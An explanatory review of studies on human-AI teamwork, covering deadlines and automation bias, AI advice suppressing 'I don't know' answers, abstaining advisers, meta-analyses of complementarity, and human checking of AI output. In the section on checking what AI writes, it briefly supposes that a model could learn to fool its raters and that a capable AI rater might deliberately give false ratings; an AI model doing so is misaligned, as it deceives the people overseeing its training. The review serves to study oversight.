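In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules for choosing a medicine. The best medicine scored 1 point and a second-best one scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it scored an average of 0.70 points per puzzle.

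One group saw the AI's recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group had no AI.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. The timers recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and 20 seconds for revising an answer, but people could take longer. In each cell below, the first figure is without timers and the second is with them. Bad advice means a recommendation of a wrong or second-best medicine.

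| Group | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73, 0.73 | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to agree with bad advice, but it also made them the fastest group. Judging by the averages, they earned about 1.08 points a minute under pressure, compared with 0.83 for people who answered before seeing the advice. Without timers, both groups earned about 0.6. Seeing the advice first is therefore attractive when speed matters and wrong answers carry no penalty, as in these puzzles. A quizbowl team would have to subtract the penalties for the extra wrong answers.

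Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants in half by how often they agreed with bad advice. The half that agreed less often scored higher than both the AI and people without AI, even under time pressure, while the other half did not. This comparison is partly circular, because people who reject bad advice will naturally score better. But when the researchers split people by how often they agreed with bad advice in the first ten minutes, the half that agreed less often still mostly outscored both the AI and people without AI in the last ten. A short practice session might therefore identify people who need protection from bad advice. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who these people would be.

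### Experts against a countdown

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

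Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points on average, or 15.3 with the countdown. With the AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2. The AI improved the estimates overall and may have reduced the effect of the deadline, although the test for that was inconclusive.

The experts also moved further toward the AI's estimates under time pressure. The researchers measured this with an index that is 0 if someone keeps their own estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% scores 0.5. The index averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The experts' confidence hardly changed, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which covers the same experiment.

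The index ignores the direction of a change, so it would still have been 0.25 if the expert had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%. Hasty estimates may vary more, so the index could rise under pressure even if people gave the AI no extra weight. A later analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), accounted for direction by predicting each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. It also found that the AI's estimate had more weight under pressure, though slightly less than the expert's own first estimate.

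Some genetic tests depend on whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. The experts switched to the AI's answer on this question in 67 of 560 cases. Only 29 of those switches corrected an error, while 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even though the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average.

The countdown didn't change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made these errors more severe, because the average miss rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered misses, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some experts might also have changed their minds after two weeks even without AI advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

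### Where the deadline falls

A deadline can also make people use AI advice less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. When people had less time to reconsider, they were less likely to follow the AI and tended to stick with their first answer.

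This fits the other results if people under pressure favour the answer they already have, which is the AI's when it appears with the question and their own when they have already committed to one. The tissue experiment is a mixed case, because after two weeks the experts may not have remembered their first estimates.

The evidence doesn't show that deadlines increase reliance mainly on wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues measured agreement only when the advice was bad, so their figures can't show whether people also accepted more good advice. The pathologists moved towards the AI across all the images. *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory study of workers serving queues of customers, found that a heavier workload and a better algorithm each made people more willing to use the algorithm's advice.

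In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found that accurate AI reduced the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without a deadline. Their three experiments involved more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The most plausible reading is that a deadline on the whole task makes people rely on advice in general, which helps or hurts depending on how good the advice is.

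Less is known about who is most affected by deadlines and penalties. Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But this is a difference in overall reliance, and doesn't show that deadlines affect novices more. Novices in the quizbowl display experiment buzzed early, but they had no opponents to race, so their result doesn't show this either.

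### Slowing the AI to human speed

An AI can also cause problems by acting faster than its partner can follow. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, studied this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup under a time limit. In one study, the AI cook acted on every frame. In the other, the same AI waited between actions for about as long as human players do.

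The researchers divided the number of soups that human-AI teams delivered by the number that two humans or two copies of the AI delivered, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean complementarity. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slow one. Even with the slow AI, human-AI teams delivered fewer soups than two humans did.

Part of the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 comes from an easier comparison. Slowing the AI also slowed the team of two AIs, which had been far ahead at full speed and was now level with two humans. The mixed teams themselves therefore improved less than the rise in the score suggests.

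The division of labour was clearer with the slow AI. People working with the fast AI did most of every job. The slow AI concentrated on putting onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivery. The AI had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so its training had not covered slower human partners. Training it with partners of different speeds might work as well as slowing it down.

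Quizbowl teammates need to coordinate less than cooks sharing a kitchen, because one correct buzz ends the tossup. But if an AI buzzes as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, its teammates have no chance to stop it. A short warning before each buzz would let them object, though an opponent might buzz first.

### When a wrong answer costs money

When wrong answers carry a penalty, declining to answer is often the best choice, but people seldom do it once they have an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer.

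The study used details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI would make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, which ruled out the usual defence of following advice, that the adviser is normally right.

In the first experiment, 314 people either had no AI or could ask one about each question. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with it. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored wrong answers instead of live ones. This time, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with it.

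In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second of these, participants saw a reminder of the payments at every question. In the third, they also saw the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
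| Payments explained once (812 people): unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Same experiment: paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payments repeated (843 people): unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Same experiment: paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer automatic (853 people): unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Same experiment: paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three unpaid comparisons, people were right on 27.5% of questions without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that explained the payments only once, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the unpaid groups averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

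*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the fall from 44% to 3% together with the accuracy and confidence figures, but they come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, far fewer people declined to answer even without AI, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

Payments helped in two ways. People asked the AI less often, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in the experiment with reminders, and they gave more right answers when the AI was available. But among people with the AI, payments raised the share of declined answers by at most about 6 percentage points, and the AI's effect on declining was about as large with payments as without.

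By the averages in the table, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about 1 cent. Anyone who declined every question would have done better than the average person in either group.

The confidence ratings may explain why the penalty had so little effect. Paid participants with access to the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the break-even level of 50%. If they meant this as a probability, answering made sense given their estimate, although the estimate was badly wrong. The penalty would have to be more than 2.8 times the reward before someone 73.5% sure should decline to answer. Making people less sure of bad advice may therefore work better than raising the penalty for errors.

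Higher stakes don't always make people more sceptical of AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to decide when more was at stake, but tended to defer to wrong advice slightly more often, though this second difference was not statistically clear. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payments and feedback also did not protect people from a faulty AI.

### What always-wrong advice can't measure

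Marcoccia and colleagues measured the harm from bad advice, as they intended. Their study can't show whether access to an AI helps overall, because participants almost never had a chance to benefit from a right answer. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly.

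A rough calculation gives the accuracy at which AI advice starts to help unpaid participants. Suppose that when the AI is right, they give its answer 90% of the time and otherwise answer wrongly. Suppose also that when it is wrong, they still answer correctly 7% of the time, as in the experiment with automatic advice. If the AI is right on a share *q* of questions, they will be right on 0.90*q* + 0.07(1 − *q*) of them. This exceeds the 27% they managed alone once *q* is above about 24%.

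When people are paid for their answers, they lose money for wrong ones. They gain an average of 8 cents per question when the AI is right and lose 6.5 cents when it is wrong. Without the AI, they lose 0.7 cents. The AI therefore helps only if its accuracy, *q*, is above 40%, the point at which 8*q* − 6.5(1 − *q*) exceeds −0.7. The 90% is an assumption, but the comparison shows how a penalty raises the accuracy an AI needs before its advice is worth showing.

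By the same calculation, a model should show its answer to questions this hard only when the answer has more than a 40% chance of being right. This assumes that people react to occasional advice as they do to constant advice.

### A model that sometimes declines to advise

But people may react differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

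One group always received advice from the AI. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers actually withheld the advice at random, and all the advice they showed was sound. This separates how people respond to a selective adviser from the effect of any improvement in the advice itself.

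On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen. The table shows how often they accepted it. The experts are the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically clear, but the fall among the non-experts could be due to chance. How skilled people thought they were predicted their response to the selective AI, while their actual accuracy before advice did not.

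Experts seem to have stayed willing to accept the selective AI's corrections rather than become more willing. Before the AI first declined, experts in the two groups accepted its corrections of their bad choices at similar rates, 60.6% and 56.7%. Afterwards, the acceptance rate was 67.2% with the selective AI and had dropped to 41.4% with the constant one. The selective AI may also have improved the experts' final choices, though this result was exploratory.

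Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Experts with the selective AI rated the task less demanding (2.14 out of 5 instead of 2.64), while non-experts' ratings didn't change. But they estimate that the reduced effort explains only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance among experts, out of a difference of about 15. They attribute almost none of the rest to a direct effect, but only because they assume that effect would be the same for experts and non-experts.

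Because all the advice was sound, accepting more of it could not do harm, as it could with a fallible AI. In the alien puzzles, people without timers agreed with bad advice more often when the AI gave advice only some of the time. A model that declines to answer some questions should therefore be good at recognising its own errors, because people may trust the answers it gives more than they should.

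The experiment also required participants to choose an option. Nobody has combined it with the film questions to test whether people become more willing to say they don't know when a model gives no answer.

### Who answers first, and when to allow "I don't know"

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice slows them down but gives some protection from bad advice. In the alien puzzles, it helped most on hard questions for people prone to following bad advice. Under time pressure, they scored 55% on those questions when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. Everyone else did about equally well either way and was usually faster with the advice first.

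*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, suggests showing advice before people decide when time is short. This is reasonable for a tossup, because a player who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's guess may buzz too late. Teams don't compete to answer a bonus first, so the team can answer before seeing the AI's guess.

Answering first has a drawback for experts. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared people who saw the AI's findings from the start when reading X-rays with people who made their own diagnosis first. Citing research of this kind, Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the AI's. Cao's results suggest that a short final deadline makes this worse. If a bonus allows only a few seconds in total, organisers should leave most of that time for after the AI's answer appears.

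The time limit could also vary by question. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people longer when the AI's confidence is low, so they can move away from its suggestion. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which was hard to establish for the 2025 tournament agents.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who asked for the AI's verdict followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its right answers, so letting people choose whether to see the advice left overall accuracy about the same. The 2026 quizbowl rules give teams this choice on every bonus part, and the teams that look will tend to be unsure and so easy to persuade.

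Under those rules, teams also decide whether to abstain after seeing the AI's answer, when the film experiments suggest that people are least willing to do so. The organisers could split the decision into two steps. Before seeing the AI's answer, the team would give its own answer or say "I don't know", along with its confidence. Afterwards, a team that had said "I don't know" would have to name a clue that supports the AI's answer before adopting it. This would take extra seconds, so organisers would need to test whether it prevents more wrong answers than right ones.

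## How far the findings hold outside quiz games

In experiments on other tasks, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two did alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, to compare tasks scored on different scales. If scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, a *g* of −0.23 is a shortfall of 2.3 points. The table compares human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

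| Experiments | *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

The combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = +0.64). AI usually helped people, but not enough to justify involving them when the AI was already more accurate.

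The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically clear. A more recent study of doctors' writing fits the pattern. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for physician-revised AI drafts, compared with 65% for physicians' own text and 53% for unrevised AI text. Someone revising a draft can keep the good parts and replace the bad ones, so the ceiling for choosing between two answers doesn't apply. Quizbowl bonuses are more like the choices, because the team mostly picks from the answers it already has.

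To explain why it matters whether people or the AI do better alone, Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying bird pictures. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

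Part of the difference may arise simply because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Someone who ignores the AI completely will match the better party when people are better at the task, but will fall well short of it when the AI is better. People could therefore judge advice equally well on both kinds of task and still appear to do worse when the AI is better.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

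In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and argue that the verdict was too pessimistic. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Experiments in only 10 of the 74 papers gave any such feedback. In the rest, people had little chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

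Results with feedback averaged a *g* of +0.12, and those without it averaged −0.17. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the explanations are.

This is a good argument for testing feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback would turn the losses into gains. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The +0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to +0.48. The loss from explanations without feedback is better established, since it comes from 148 results and its range is entirely below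 zero. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the press release for the reanalysis, adds that it is unclear how far the results apply to language models.

Quizbowl players hear the right answer after each question and see AI explanations on bonus questions. This combination of feedback and explanations did best in the reanalysis, and few other experiments provided it.

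### Checking what AI writes

Much recent work on complementarity is about checking AI output. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. If raters approve a false answer because it looks convincing, training can make the model produce more such answers. Raters will probably miss more errors as models take on harder work, and AI raters may share the blind spots of the models they check.

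*Human-AI Complementarity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. A model that learns to fool one kind of rater, human or AI, may not fool the other. People also have to be consulted about their own values, which change over time. And a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately give false ratings.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's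 on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

They then tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved average accuracy. This evidence helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. With evidence alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%.

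Some of that last improvement may have come from practice. The people who saw evidence came from a pool that had taken part in earlier rounds, and the researchers compared them with unassisted people from the first round. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

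### A wider range of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether this success carries over to other kinds of questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and facts to look up. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. More than 420 online workers also took part, and at least three of them answered each question.

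Xu and colleagues set aside 300 short factual questions because the model got 98.3% of the test portion right. On the other 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the workers was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the model alone. The researchers calculated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an improvement that small, so the gain could easily be luck.

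People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would give an accuracy of about 78%. These figures imply that the model was right and the people wrong on about 28% of questions. To match the model's accuracy, a rule for choosing between them would have to be right in about 76% of the cases where exactly one had the answer. The confidence rules used the model's answer on at least 93% of questions. This avoided most of the mistakes that come from replacing a correct model answer with a wrong human one, but it left most of the 8.9% uncorrected.

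The two studies' results differ most where the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking study, people did about 11 percentage points better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In the other study, on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the workers' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. The questions the model was unsure about were mostly hard for the workers too.

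Other signs might work better than confidence. Among the questions that involved looking up facts, all 12 that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one search, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better on questions that required connecting several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A rule could count the steps in a question, but 12 cases are too few to show that it would work on new questions.

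### Showing two answers or dividing the question

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

About two thirds of this improvement came from the 46 questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People took the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The improvement was smaller when the researchers combined people's answers by majority vote, which was right on 38.5% of questions with the two suggestions and 35.2% without them.

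Showing people two suggestions helped most when the suggestions gave them something easy to check. For example, someone who had read a long story could return to the passage that a suggestion pointed to. On tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem. They also tended to favour the first suggestion when the second was right.

In the other kind of help, subtask delegation, the model hands parts of a question to a person. GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answered them and assigned a confidence level to each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions where confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the model's answers to the others. The model then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows majority-vote accuracy for people alone and with this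 help.

| Kind of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | With subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |

The method suits questions that can be split into separate searches. If a question asks for a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events, a person can look up each event separately. On questions like this, people supplied almost half of the smaller answers, and the combination scored higher than AI alone and higher than people alone, though it beat people by only two questions out of 20. On the stories, people supplied almost none of the smaller answers, so the 63% is essentially the model's own score.

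The science questions often required someone to consider several facts about a molecule at once, and dividing these into subtasks lost the connections between them. Sometimes the model was confident in every subtask, so it never asked for help, but still reached the wrong conclusion. In some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into symbols but omitted the step of solving the puzzle. Subtask delegation also failed on every question about whether an AI had behaved deceptively, because the subtasks covered the topic of the conversation and not the AI's conduct. Over all 122 questions, subtask delegation lowered people's majority accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%.

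Several of the same researchers tried again with stronger models and more questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 online workers. The workers' majority was right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. To match Sonnet alone, a team would need to choose correctly in about 55% of the cases where exactly one was right.

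Even so, Shi and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to choose. They tried 260 combinations of question set, model, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of people alone and AI alone.

They had also improved both kinds of help. People now saw three suggested answers in random order, without the model's confidence, to discourage them from taking the first. But on questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With the new version of subtask delegation, accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help improved accuracy when the model was right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

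The researchers didn't assign people to the conditions at random, but these declines are large. The earlier study may have missed the problem because it gave help only on questions where the model had low confidence. Shi and colleagues gave help on all questions, including those the model answered incorrectly with high confidence.

### Experts and recent models

The 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether experts still make the best models more accurate. Michigan Public and JMIR describe a study that compared doctors with a language model on real cases from a Boston emergency room. According to JMIR, two doctors judged assessments of 76 cases without knowing whether a colleague or the model had written them. The cases covered three stages, from arrival to admission, so information accumulated as it does in a tossup. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*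 (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying the model outperformed the physicians. But the model used only text, whereas doctors normally also see and hear the patient. The study compared doctors with the model, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be together.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors with AI help in a randomised study. Their performance didn't differ clearly from that of the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial advantage for either.

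Human-AI teams are now compared with AI alone because, in earlier trials, it scored higher than doctors who used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports another trial in which doctors benefited much more from AI. They scored 75% without AI, 85% when they consulted it first and 82% when they consulted it second, but the AI alone scored 87%.

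*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for people working with AI. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over AI alone. These findings are compatible, because doctors may perform better with AI than without it but still no better than AI alone.

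Showing doctors several possible answers hasn't clearly solved the problem either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers counted physicians in the list condition as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top five.

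Other expert work shows more room for people to contribute. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models judged 89 management research pitches correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of experts. The experts were right on 13 pitches that the models got wrong, so a team that always chose the correct judgment when either side had it would score 77.5%. But the models were right on 32 that the experts got wrong, so a team would need to choose correctly on more than 71% of those 45 pitches to beat the models.

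Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, studied teams checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams did worse when AI did more of the work, and teams that used AI as an assistant did no better than teams without it.

People had a much larger lead in *EuroExec* (2026), which tested six leading models on 413 questions about European business decisions. The questions had no single right answer, so experts graded the responses using checklists and rating scales. The best models answered about half of the questions acceptably, while human experts did so for more than 90%. The study didn't test experts working with AI, but it suggests that people may still be the stronger partner on this kind of work, which was the more favourable case for human-AI teams in the meta-analysis.

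### How professional work differs from a quiz

Measuring complementarity requires known answers, which quizbowl always has. In medicine, a later biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, but a lawyer who advises a client to settle will never learn what the court would have decided. Expert graders can judge the answers instead, as in *EuroExec*, but an AI will lose marks when it is right and the graders are wrong.

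Even when a right answer exists, people may get it too late to learn much from it. Quizbowl teams chose better AI teammates and muted bad ones after seeing answers marked within seconds. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and might never hear about a patient who goes to another hospital. The healthcare review found that studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. Findings about how teams learn to rely on AI therefore apply best to work where people regularly learn how their decisions turned out.

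The findings may also depend on who the users are. The tournament teams were experienced players, and they chose well when their AI teammates disagreed. Most of the people in the studies by Xu, Shi and their colleagues had no special knowledge of the subjects, so those results may underestimate what experts could contribute. But expertise doesn't guarantee better use of advice. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, tend to distrust algorithms the most. It also warns that doctors may lose skills they leave to AI, as some who use AI during colonoscopies already have. The best performance that people and AI can reach together could therefore decline over several years, which a one-day tournament can't show.

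Another difference is that quizbowl players know the exact penalty for a mistake. The formula for break-even confidence works in other settings, but the quizbowl thresholds don't carry over, and people have to agree on how bad each error is before they can calculate new ones. Suppose one doctor thinks that missing a disease is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. That doctor should order the test if the chance of disease is above 5%. A colleague who thinks a missed disease is only four times as bad should order it above 20%. They will disagree about a patient with a 10% chance of disease, even if both trust the AI's estimate completely. Declining to decide may also do harm, because a referral can delay treatment.

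Other researchers, like the tournament organisers, have chosen questions on which teamwork could help. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left plenty of errors for people to correct. Models may make far fewer errors in ordinary work. On the short factual questions that Xu and colleagues set aside, people were right 81.7% of the time and the model 98.3%. Someone checking the model's answers would have found only about one error in every 60, so even a perfect choice between the person's answer and the model's could have added at most 1.7 percentage points.
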